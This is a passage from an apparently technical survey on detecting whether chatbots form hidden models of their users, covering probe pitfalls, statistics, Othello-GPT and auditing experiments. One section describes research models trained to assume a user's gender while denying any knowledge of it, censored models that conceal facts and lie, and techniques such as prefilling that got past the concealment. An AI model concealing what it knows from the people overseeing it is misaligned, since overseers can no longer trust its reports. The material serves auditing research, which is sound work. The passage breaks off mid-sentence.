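The patch produces exactly the right output, but it does so by activating the second unit, which is dormant for every real input. The network ordinarily gets this output from the third unit alone. The same thing could happen with a user attribute if a probe's direction combines activations that vary with the attribute but don't affect the output with activations that can affect the output but never vary.

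Makelov and colleagues propose removing the ineffective part of the direction and patching again. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch does nothing. They also recommend checking how much the effective part varies across real examples. Other researchers dispute their interpretation of one case in a real language model, but the arithmetic of the small network shows that the error is possible.

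An edit can have a larger effect without being better evidence, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They compared learned directions, which a training procedure had chosen for their effect on the output, with a full patch, which copied all the activations at the same place. The full patch involves no training and only transfers activations that the network produced. In one test with film reviews, a single learned direction changed the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as much as the full patch did.

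Patching one part of the activations can have a larger effect than patching all of them if the rest has an opposite effect. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the full patch. If one part has an effect of 3 and the full patch has an effect of 1, the remaining activations must contribute about −2. Training that rewards larger effects tends to select the first part and leave out the opposing one. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared.

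An assessor could make the same comparison for a user attribute by copying all the activations at the edited layer from a matched conversation with a different user. If steering changes the mortgage explanation but copying all the activations does not, the network may contain opposing signals that cancel out in ordinary use, or steering may have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

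## Why a weak or failed probe does not show that the user model is absent

Suppose a probe identifies the user's gender correctly in 51 percent of conversations, on data with equal numbers of men and women. The network may have no information about gender, or the probe may be unable to read it. An identity that Zhu and Rudzicz published in 2020, and that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, shows why the score alone cannot settle which it is:

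probe's loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + probe's error.

The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the activations, which is 1 bit for an even split between men and women. I(*T*; *R*) is the information about the attribute in the activations. The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best probabilities the activations allow.

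A probe that gives every user even odds of being male or female has a loss of 1 bit. The loss is the same whether the activations contain no information about the user's gender and the probe is faultless (1 − 0 + 0), or the activations fully determine the user's gender and the probe can read none of that information (1 − 1 + 1).

### Information in a form that the probe cannot read

Suppose a chatbot's users all have either French or English as their first language. One direction in its activations encodes the language of the conversation, and another encodes whether the user writes that language like a native speaker or a learner. Together, these two features determine the user's first language.

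| Conversation | User writes like | First language |
|---|---|---|
| French | a native speaker | French |
| French | a learner | English |
| English | a native speaker | English |
| English | a learner | French |

The user's first language is French when exactly one of two statements is true, "the conversation is in English" or "the user writes like a native speaker". This is an exclusive-or (XOR) relation. If the four combinations are equally common, half of the users with each first language converse in French and half write like learners, so the two groups have the same average activations. Logistic regression then gives every user even odds, and the probe is right 50 percent of the time. (A different linear rule could get three of the four combinations right, but minimising the logistic loss does not lead to it.) The chatbot could still use both features to choose the language in which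 it explains a difficult word. In general, information can be encoded in a form that a given class of probes cannot detect.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the board itself. Keeping track of the board is difficult because each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The researchers trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did this poorly but small neural network probes did it well, which suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a non-linear form.

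In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler explanation. Some neurons reversed their response with every move. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The disc's colour is the XOR of that feature and whose turn it is. A linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move was almost perfect.

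*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the probes across layers. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

An accuracy of 75 percent looks like a partial success against the 61.8 percent from choosing each square's most common state at each point in the game, but *How High Is 0.6?* reports a stronger baseline. A classifier given features such as which player placed each disc, but not which discs were later flipped, is right for 80 percent of squares. The linear probe for colour reached only 74 percent in the same analysis, and adding the activations to a linear classifier that already had the features lowered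 its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. With the categories "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the linear probe reached 99 percent, and adding the activations raised the classifier's accuracy by 18 points.

Othello-GPT kept track of the flips and used the result to predict moves, but an assessor with only the colour probe would have concluded that it did not track them. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of a disc's owner along the linear direction, its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. The average number of errors, counted against those legal moves, fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

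An assessor can check for this problem by splitting the data, as Nanda did with the moves. In the invented example, separate probes for French and English conversations would each be right every time. Large language models may also be less prone to this problem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's 2024 observation that linear probes can often read XORs of features in such models. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* studies, however, reading an XOR requires much larger weights than reading a single feature, so a probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights could still miss the XOR.

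### The wrong layer, or too early

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tried to predict which of five ingredients, such as garlic and sugar, a Llama 3.1 8B model would leave out of a recipe. The probes read the activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. The model nearly always left out some ingredients and rarely left out others, so guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient, without using the activations, was right 77.4 percent of the time.

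| Layer | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

At layer 8, both probes did exactly as well as the predictor that ignored the activations. The linear probe on the last layer, a natural place to look, did 9 points worse than that predictor. Only the middle of the network gave a positive result. Even there the probes missed some information, because the model's own statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes 87.8 percent of the time.

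The gain at layer 24 is modest evidence. It was measured on 100 test dishes and comes almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, and Agarwal warns that the probe may have detected which ingredients suit a dish. The example also concerns what a model will do rather than what it assumes about a user. But probes for user attributes depend on the layer too. Yan and colleagues selected layers separately for each type of demographic cue. Holmov and colleagues used one layer per model for all 13 attributes, choosing the one with the best combined score for reading and editing. That layer may work poorly for a particular attribute.

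A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. When a chatbot processes new text, it can still use the activations of earlier tokens. Information about the user can therefore remain at the words "as a dad of three" until a later request makes it relevant, and a probe on the last token may not find it.

The network may also not have made the inference yet. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network's activations at one token are useful later. In "pre-caching", the network computes features that will help only with future text. In "breadcrumbs", it computes features that help with the next token, and later steps reuse the results. If breadcrumbs better describe a chatbot, it would not normally infer the gender of someone who asks for a bread recipe, and a probe would correctly find no inference at that point. But if the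 same person then asks what to wear to a wedding, the chatbot may combine the earlier cues and recommend a dress.

The negative reading after the bread recipe is therefore accurate for that moment, but it doesn't show that the chatbot never makes the inference. An assessor can look for such inferences by adding follow-up requests, like those used to measure revealed beliefs, and reading the activations just before each answer.

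### The wrong training data

A probe learns whatever separates the groups in its training data, which may differ from what separates them in ordinary conversations. To test how much this matters, Holmov and colleagues put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of everyday tasks, producing 15,000 short texts, most of which stated a user attribute. They trained one set of linear probes on these texts and another on the models' beliefs in the study's main corpus of real conversations and adversarial prompts. They tested both sets on both kinds of text. On the corpus, they scored the probes against the model's own belief, which they measured with multiple-choice questions. The scores are macro F1, and guessing gives about 0.34.

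| Model | Probe trained on | Score on statements | Score on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Beliefs | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | Statements | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | Beliefs | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Statements | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Beliefs | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Other linear probes scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same conversations in the same networks, so the activations cannot be the reason the first set scored only 0.39 to 0.43. Without the second set, an assessor might have concluded that the models formed hardly any beliefs about their users.

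A probe could get a near-perfect score on the statements just by recognising sentences, because each attribute value had only four phrasings and the test texts combined new tasks with those same phrasings. The statement probes transferred to the corpus better than their F1 scores suggest. Their AUC there was 0.65 or 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5, so they ranked users somewhat correctly. They may have failed partly because they drew the boundaries between groups in the wrong places. An assessor should therefore check a ranking measure such as AUC before discarding a probe.

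Scores far below chance also deserve attention. In Marks and Tegmark's study of true and false statements, one probe was trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another. On sentences with "smaller", it was right only 7 percent of the time in Llama 2 13B. Reversing its answers would have made it right 93 percent of the time, so the activations separated true from false sentences in that test. But a classifier given only the wording was wrong every time, so the probe may have learned a pattern in the numbers that marks true sentences with "larger" and false sentences with "smaller".

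### Missing attributes and constant assumptions

Probes miss anything the researchers did not list, such as a user's country when the list has only continents. Listed values can also go untested. For each model, Holmov and colleagues excluded between three and six of their 44 values from the probe evaluation because too few training conversations had them.

A list of attributes to probe for can omit the one that most affects the model's behaviour. In Llama, a user's position along the direction for good or bad intent alone correctly predicted whether the model would refuse a forbidden question in 88 percent of 390 cases. This position may partly reflect how harmful the question was, but editing the intent also changed the refusals. An assessor who probed only for the usual age, gender, education and income would have missed this.

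The network may also divide users up differently than the researchers do. Across the three models, the directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and style of interaction were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so these four items on the list mostly described a single distinction between users.

Other assumptions are hard to detect because the network makes them about everyone. Let **m** be the average of the activations over all conversations, and **d**(*c*) the difference between conversation *c* and that average. A linear probe with weights *θ* then computes

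⟨**m**, *θ*⟩ + ⟨**d**(*c*), *θ*⟩.

The first term is the same for every user, so it cannot help the probe tell users apart. Holmov and colleagues could describe their models' default user, the part of the user vector that all conversations share, only because some users differed from it. Their probes learned from the differences between users, and the researchers then applied the probes to the average vector.

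A probe cannot be trained to detect an assumption that the model makes about every user in the corpus, because there is no second group for comparison. Llama assumed that 94 percent of the users in the corpus were university-educated. Had the figure been 100 percent, a probe could not have been trained, but Llama could still have pitched every explanation at graduates, to the disadvantage of everyone else. An assessor can look for a constant assumption by adding users who state that they left school at 16, or by steering the network away from the suspected default, and checking whether the explanations change.

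### Too few users

Suppose a probe is tested on 100 men and 100 women and classifies the gender of 110 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 55 percent, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.035, so the 95 percent interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or about 48 to 62 percent. The result is consistent with chance accuracy, which is 50 percent, but also with an accuracy of 60 percent.

Before running a test, an assessor can calculate how many users it needs. If the probe's true accuracy is *p*, the number that gives an 80 percent chance of a result significantly above guessing is approximately

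*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success.

| True accuracy | Chance of a significant result with 200 users | Users needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81% | 195 |
| 55% | 29% | 780 |
| 52% | 8% | 4,900 |

With 200 users, a probe that is truly right 55 percent of the time will usually appear to have failed. This assumes one conversation per person. Two hundred conversations from 40 people provide less evidence, because conversations with the same person resemble one another. Comparing the probe with a text classifier instead of with guessing adds uncertainty, because the classifier's accuracy is also an estimate. Testing both on the same users helps, because the comparison then depends only on the users on whom they disagree.

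Too little training data can also weaken a probe. Garg trained his Othello probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than earlier studies used. His non-linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 89 percent accuracy, while Nanda and colleagues report 98.7 percent for the same kind of probe. His linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored only about one point lower than their linear probe. A flexible probe is thus more likely than a simple one to fail for lack of examples.

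### Conversations that reveal too little

A controlled experiment in *How High Is 0.6?* shows how a probe's score can fall because the data have become less informative. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, as in a medical meta-analysis. The network received each study's result and sampling variance. The studies also differed by a hidden amount, which the network had to infer from the spread of the results to weight the studies correctly. The probes predicted the logarithm of the total weight of the evidence from the activations.

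Garg then tested the largest network on new data in which sampling noise hid most of the real differences between studies. Because he generated the data himself, he could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. Each score is the share of the variation explained.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
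| Mostly sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling, which is the score an ideal reader of the input would get, also fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about four fifths of the headroom in both cases, so its lower score does not show that the network had stopped tracking the hidden differences.

Garg shows that headroom can disappear in two ways. In the role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues, the wording already gives the attribute away, so the floor is as high as the ceiling. In a short exchange about bread, nothing in the text reveals the user's age, so the ceiling is as low as the floor. In both cases a probe fails to stand out, regardless of what the network does with better evidence.

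Nobody knows the ceiling on accuracy for real conversations. An assessor can ask people or a strong language model to identify the attribute from the full text. If they succeed, the text contains usable information that the probe missed. If they fail, the ceiling may be low, or they may have overlooked something.

A low accuracy ceiling only limits how often the network can be right about its users. A chatbot can still assume that everyone who asks about bread is a woman, or guess from a stereotype unrelated to the facts. Finding such a belief requires labels based on the network's own answers, because a probe trained on the users' true attributes would have nothing to learn.

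### The trouble with stronger probes

If a linear probe fails, the obvious next step is to try a more powerful one, which can reduce the last term in Zhu and Rudzicz's identity and so give a better estimate of the information in the activations. But success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence about what the network has inferred, because the probe may do the inferring itself. Nanda points out that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and work out the board from them, even if Othello-GPT had not.

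The non-linear Othello probes probably fell between these extremes. Nanda suspects that they combined two things the network had already computed: whose turn it was and whose disc occupied the square. Combining these is simple compared with tracking the flips, which the network had already done.

Training a probe on a network with random weights can show how much the probe does by itself, because such a network passes on traces of the text but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this as a baseline instead of random guessing. In its part-of-speech test, probes on the trained network did significantly better than probes on the randomised one only in the middle layers. In Othello-GPT, linear probes on a randomised network reached at most 37 percent, and Nanda notes that non-linear probes did not work on one either. The non-linear probes on the trained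 network therefore could not have been computing the whole board from traces of the moves.

Even if a probe does better on the trained chatbot than on a randomised network, the chatbot may not have a user model. Training may have taught it only that "dad" and "father" are related, which would make the probe's task easier, while the probe itself learns to link those words to the user's gender. Reporting several probes of increasing power, each with its own text-based floor and randomised baseline, is therefore more informative than reporting only the most accurate one.

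### When failures count as evidence

A failed probe shows only how much that probe found in the data it was tested on. Suppose a linear probe on the last token of layer 20 is tested on 400 men and 400 women and identifies the gender of 408 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 51 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 47.5 to 54.5. The assessor can say that this probe would probably be right for no more than about 55 percent of similar users. This does not limit how much the network has inferred about gender, because the result covers only one probe at one place in the network.

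It would be too sceptical to ignore such results altogether. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if all attempted probes fail, this is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is absent. How strong it is depends on how likely the probes were to succeed if the information was there. If a test detects an existing user model with probability *d* and raises a false alarm with probability *f*, a failure multiplies the odds that the user model exists by

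(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose a network is as likely as not to have a user model, and a test for one has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the test detects 90 percent of existing user models, a failure lowers the probability that the network has one from 50 to about 10 percent. If it detects only 30 percent, the probability falls to 42 percent. Three failures of this weaker test would lower it to 29 percent, but only if the tests can fail for independent reasons. In Othello-GPT, the accuracy of linear probes for disc colour stayed between 74 and 75 percent across seven successive layers. All seven probes failed for the same reason, so the later failures added almost no evidence to the first.

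Researchers can estimate how likely a probe is to succeed by running a positive control, a case in which they know the information is present. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) used two such controls in a study of a language model that had lost specialist knowledge when its developers converted it to a more compact form. The study used a probe to predict the correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions from the last layer's activations. On artificial activations, the probe was always right when the answer was linearly encoded and about as accurate as guessing when it was not. Its accuracy was 43.8 percent on the original model and 26.2 percent on the converted one, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

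The test had 14,042 questions, so the failure was not due to a small sample. The converted model also answered only 24.3 percent of the questions correctly, which is consistent with the probe's failure. The study concludes that the specialist information was largely absent from the converted model's activations. The conversion could still have moved some of it to another layer, or into a form that a linear probe cannot read, but either explanation would now need separate evidence.

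For a user model, the controls could be users who state the attribute somewhere in a long conversation, or a network with a planted user model. The controls must be about as difficult as the real case. The probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on statements scored 0.98 or 0.99 when users stated their attributes, so they would have passed an easy control. They still missed most of what the same networks represented about users in the corpus.

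## Models that use a user attribute but deny knowing it

Researchers can plant a user model in a network and also train the network to conceal it. The concealment can make this a harder positive control than a user who states an attribute. Because the researchers know what a detection method should find, they can count how often it misses. When a method finds nothing in an ordinary chatbot, there may have been nothing to find.

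Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to treat every user as a woman and another to treat every user as a man. Both models deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers measured how often various methods helped a separate language model, the auditor, identify the gender each model had been trained to assume.

### Planting the gender

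Both models started as Gemma 2 9B. The training data included 500 first-person questions on topics such as health and clothes, with answers that suited one gender. For example, the answer to a question about daily iron intake was 18 mg in the female model's data and 8 mg in the male model's. The questions did not state the user's gender, so each model had to learn it from the answers.

Another 225 examples taught the model to conceal this knowledge. In 150 of them, the user asks about their own gender and the model replies that it cannot tell. The researchers added the other 75 because the model was confusing "my gender" with "your gender". In these, it replies that an AI has no gender.

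The researchers also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. Training on a small, narrow dataset can bias a network's activations toward the trained topic even in unrelated conversations, which makes planted knowledge unrealistically easy to find. This happened in an earlier version of the study with a companion model that concealed a secret word.

A model that denies knowing something may simply not know it. To rule this out, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 400 questions, each with two possible answers, one correct for women and the other for men. Untuned Gemma scored about as well as guessing. Without being told the user's gender, the trained models scored about as well as untuned Gemma did when each question began by stating it.

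### How often the auditor found the gender

The auditor, the smaller model Gemma 3 4B, was told that the other model had learned the user's gender. It had to guess whether that gender was "male" or "female". In each trial it received one question and one reply, usually with additional evidence. Some questions were about everyday topics where gender rarely mattered, such as how to sit properly at a desk. Others were direct attempts to make the model reveal the gender. The results are averages over the female and male models.

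| Additional evidence | Everyday questions | Direct questions | Implied miss rate, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 50.5% | 99% |
| **From text only** | | | |
| Reply after many examples of an assistant revealing secrets | – | 56.1% | 88% |
| Reply with more random word choice | – | 59.8% | 80% |
| Reply whose opening the auditor supplied (prefilling) | – | 95.5% | 9% |
| Next user message, written by the model | – | 97.7% | 5% |
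| **From activations** | | | |
| Reply after adding random noise to the activations | – | 57.1% | 86% |
| Words most similar to the activations | 55.7% | 57.9% | 84% |
| Words predicted from a middle layer (logit lens) | 68.2% | 66.2% | 68% |
| Words most similar to active features | 57.6% | 60.7% | 79% |
| Descriptions of active features | 85.4% | 87.0% | 26% |

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a short description of the kind of text that activates it.

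The last column corrects for random guesses, which are right half the time. If a method reveals the gender in a share *d* of trials and the auditor guesses randomly in the rest, its accuracy is *A* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. The miss rate, 1 − *d*, is therefore 2(1 − *A*). The logit lens's accuracy of 66 percent implies that it missed the gender in about two thirds of trials.

The experiment does not give a false-alarm rate, because the auditor could not answer that the model assumed nothing about gender. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor readings from untuned Gemma, and its accuracy was between 42 and 52 percent. But a method that always answered "female" would also score 50 percent on average across the two models.

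Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5 percent and a network has a 50 percent chance of having a user model. If the feature descriptions reveal no user model in one trial, that chance drops to about 22 percent. This result is useful evidence that the network has no user model, but it is far from proof.

### Why text-only methods did best

The concealment training taught the model to refuse to answer certain questions. Prefilling skips the refusal by supplying the start of a reply that is about to name the gender, which the model then continues. Another method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may work because the model learned secrecy as part of the assistant's role and might not apply it when writing as the user.

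Both methods also make the network itself convert its internal information into a word. When researchers read activations, other tools have to do this conversion and can lose information. The words most similar to the activations sometimes included both male and female terms, which misled the auditor. The auditor also performed poorly with long lists, so the researchers had it select the gender-related features from 200 descriptions before it guessed.

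Another explanation, from Cywiński and colleagues, is that a model can refuse to answer a question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. This fits the results for their secret-word model, where an auditor using the logit lens found the word 84 percent of the time when the model was giving hints but only 4 percent on direct questions. It does not fit the gender results, where the feature descriptions worked slightly better on direct questions. The gender readings came from words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question, which the model processes before it begins to refuse.

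Internal access was therefore not sufficient, even though the models' activations contained evidence of the user's gender. Text-only methods are not always sufficient either. The success of prefilling depended heavily on the wording. The researchers tried ten openings on a validation set, and success rates ranged from 45 to 88 percent, with an average of 59 percent. They could pick the best opening because they knew the correct answer, which an assessor of an ordinary chatbot would not. They also tuned the activation methods, for example by choosing which layer to use.

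The most successful text-only method also requires more than the usual access to a chatbot, because it has the model complete a user's message. Cywiński and colleagues count the method as text-only but note that standard interfaces do not let outsiders do this.

### Later methods that read activations

Newer activation methods nearly match or outperform the text-only ones. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that answer questions about activations, like those of Choi and colleagues, but on a more varied set of about a million examples. On direct questions to the gender models, their decoder was right 97 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent when it read only the last ten tokens. Its training included no activations from the gender models, but it did include judging whether a text was about a man or a woman. A decoder with narrower training scored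 91 percent at the best learning rate (the setting that controls how fast a network changes during training) but only 65 percent at the second best.

The same method can also have very different miss rates in different studies. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used feature descriptions on the same gender models and reported 58 percent accuracy on direct questions, compared with 87 percent in the original study. It used a different layer and auditor, and gave the auditor 20 descriptions instead of 200. It also kept only descriptions that explicitly mentioned gender, because accuracy otherwise fell to chance. A miss rate therefore applies to a whole procedure, including the layer and the auditor, rather than to a general technique such as sparse autoencoders.

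Decoders can be much less reliable outside such tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released decoders often gave vague answers and made up details when pressed to be specific. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activations. Paraphrasing cannot explain the results on the gender models, since the questions did not reveal the user's gender, but it could explain a correct answer about an ordinary conversation that mentions a husband or a dress.

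### A gender that never changes

The gender models learn the user's gender in training, and the user's questions don't reveal it. A classifier given only those questions can therefore do no better than chance, or 50 percent, and any better result must come from the network. This solves a problem with the role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues, where a classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes.

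Each model assumes the same gender for every user, so researchers cannot train a probe by comparing users. They could train one to distinguish the activations of the model that assumes users are female from those of the model that assumes they are male, but the probe might detect a difference between the two networks that is unrelated to gender.

Balasubramanian and Feizi avoid this problem by comparing the trained model with untuned Gemma. A language model writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in gender, and the difference between their average activations gives a gender direction **d**. The method then runs the same question through both networks and computes

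⟨**h**(trained) − **h**(untuned), **d**⟩,

where **h** stands for the activations at words such as "I" and "my". The sign of the result indicates the gender. This was right 94 percent of the time, averaged over everyday and direct questions, while the decoder of Karvonen and colleagues reached 91 percent in the same comparison.

An outside assessor rarely has a copy of the chatbot that is identical except for the user model. Decoders may also depend on such a copy. Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders on untuned Gemma, whereas in another experiment, decoders trained from models that already had a planted quirk rarely identified the quirk.

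The gender models also test assumptions about users in general better than inferences about individuals. Karvonen and colleagues tested knowledge that differs between people, using an artificial version of a model recognizing a named user without saying so. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them a message containing only a name. Their decoders identified the right attribute, such as favourite food, from the activations about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, so the decoders' low scores may partly reflect fragile knowledge in the models.

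### Is planted knowledge easier to find?

Planted knowledge could be easier to find than a user model that arose on its own. The gender models learned one attribute with two values in a single round of training, and the auditor knew what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that secrets learned through longer training would be spread more widely through the network. Success in such an easy setting may not carry over to natural conversations, as with the probes Holmov and colleagues trained on stated attributes.

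It could also be harder to find, because developers do not normally train a chatbot to deny a particular inference about its users. An ordinary chatbot might answer when asked.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which had learned in training to hide correct information about sensitive topics, so the researchers did not have to plant a secret. Prefilling was again among the most effective methods for drawing out the information, along with giving examples in the prompt and training the model to be honest. Probes detected lies about as well as a language model that read only the text, with less compute. Prefilling therefore also works on secrets that researchers did not plant, although these secrets concerned facts about the world, not the user.

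### Can a model report the age it has inferred?

Informal experiments in 2025 tested for a similar gap in Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to conceal anything. Probes identified the user's age group with up to 95 percent accuracy in 600 role-played conversations from Chen and colleagues' data. But when asked to choose between child, adolescent, adult and older adult, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". It also did poorly when asked to reply with a random code that stood for the user's age group.

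The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples of these conversations while the model had to answer without any. The result therefore may not be evidence of knowledge that the model cannot report. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the wording of such conversations is enough to predict age, so the probes' accuracy does not show that the model had inferred it. The code task also requires the model to match an age group to a random string. Testing the model on users who state their age would show whether such a small model can do that.

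Steering the activations toward the correct age group made the model's answers more accurate, and steering away from it made the coded answers less accurate. But the researchers supplied the correct age group by steering, so this does not show that the model already had that information.

### Hidden knowledge or a badly placed threshold

A model that always answers "child" may still give "child" a higher probability when the user is a child than when the user is an adult. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied this possibility with logic problems. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time.

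Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" to get a margin, *m*. The model answers "yes" whenever *m* is above 0, and *m* was above 0 for all 1,200 conclusions. But valid conclusions generally had higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the activations reached 0.964.

The researchers then moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, setting it on some types of logic problem and testing it on others. This raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to the activations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on 0.

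When a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the margin with a probe helps to distinguish three explanations:

| Explanation | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | Informative | Informative |
| Concealed knowledge | Uninformative | Informative |
| No knowledge detected | Uninformative | Uninformative |

Most of the apparent hidden knowledge in the logic problems came from a bad threshold. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the 0.6B model and only 0.008 in the 8B model. But when the small model had to say where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid, its activations contained noticeably more information than the answer scores for short routes, where the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59. For longer routes, both were close to chance, at 0.58 and 0.54.

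One could apply the same test to age by recording the log-probability of each age group in every conversation, which the 2025 experiments did not do. From each group's log-probability, one would subtract that group's average over an equal number of users from all four groups, then choose the group with the highest remaining value. If this made the answers accurate, the model could report age but had a strong bias toward answering "child".

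A similar bias could explain why some prefilled openings seemed useless on the gender models. An opening that made both models answer "female" would score 50 percent, even if the female model gave that answer a much higher probability than the male model did. An assessor who can see the probabilities should compare them with a reference model's before concluding that an opening reveals nothing.

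## Changing who the user is while keeping the task the same

An assessor who can only exchange text with a chatbot can still test for a user model by giving the chatbot identical tasks from different users. For example, the assessor can ask for an explanation of a mortgage once as a man and once as a woman, change nothing else, and compare the explanations. For a user *u* and a baseline user 0, the average shift over *n* tasks is

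shift(*u*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*(*u*, *i*) − *y*(0, *i*)],

where *y*(*u*, *i*) is some measure of the output for task *i*, such as a grade, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both users bring the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

### Designing the comparison

The user's identity can appear in the message, a system prompt, a memory file or an e-mail address, or only through hints, like the foods and hobbies that Yan and colleagues used. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tried five ways of telling a language model about the programmer it was helping. They chose the one that produced the most references to the programmer's background in the output. This choice makes an effect easier to detect, but the effect may be larger than in ordinary use.

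A description of a different user, equally long, is a better baseline than no description, because removing the description changes the prompt's length as well as the user's identity. Gupta and colleagues gave two models 1,055 programming problems, once without a user description and once with each of 18 descriptions of programmers who differed in nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer problems with every description, while GPT-OSS-120B did better with every one, although about a fifth of GPT-OSS's outputs were missing, mostly on hard problems. An effect shared by all 18 users probably has little to do with the model's assumptions about Brazilians or junior programmers. It may come from the extra text, or from an unusually good or bad baseline run, since each prompt ran only once.

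Differences between a model's answers to different users are easiest to interpret when the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used five collections of factual questions and two classifiers to remove any that seemed subjective. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) takes questions from an eating disorder forum and adds details about the user, such as their weight and vulnerability. A more cautious answer may be better for a vulnerable user, so the study scores each answer for safety.

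Chatbots choose their words with some randomness, so even two runs for the same user will differ. The assessor can measure this variation by repeating runs or by comparing results across many ordinary users.

Testing many identities also produces false alarms. With 18 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 percent. Gemini was significantly less accurate for eight of Gupta and colleagues' 18 users before correction for multiple tests, but for only one afterwards, a junior non-binary programmer from India (64.0 percent, against 67.6 percent with no description). Gemini solved 78 problems only without this description and 40 only with it. If the description made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0007. This is below the 0.0028 threshold set by the strictest correction, which divides 0.05 by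 the number of tests.

### Prominent AI researchers and ordinary users

In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues at Transluce published a test with 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups:

- prominent people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers
- unknown people with the same employers as the first group
- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline

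The unknown AI workers had the same names as the ordinary Americans, so comparing those two groups isolates the effect of the employer. Comparing the unknown workers with the prominent people isolates the effect of a recognised name.

Claude Code already includes the user's account e-mail address in the text the model reads. The researchers set this address, named the working folder after the user, and added a memory file with the user's name and professional background. When asked what it knew about the famous users, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 percent of them.

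The four tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity:

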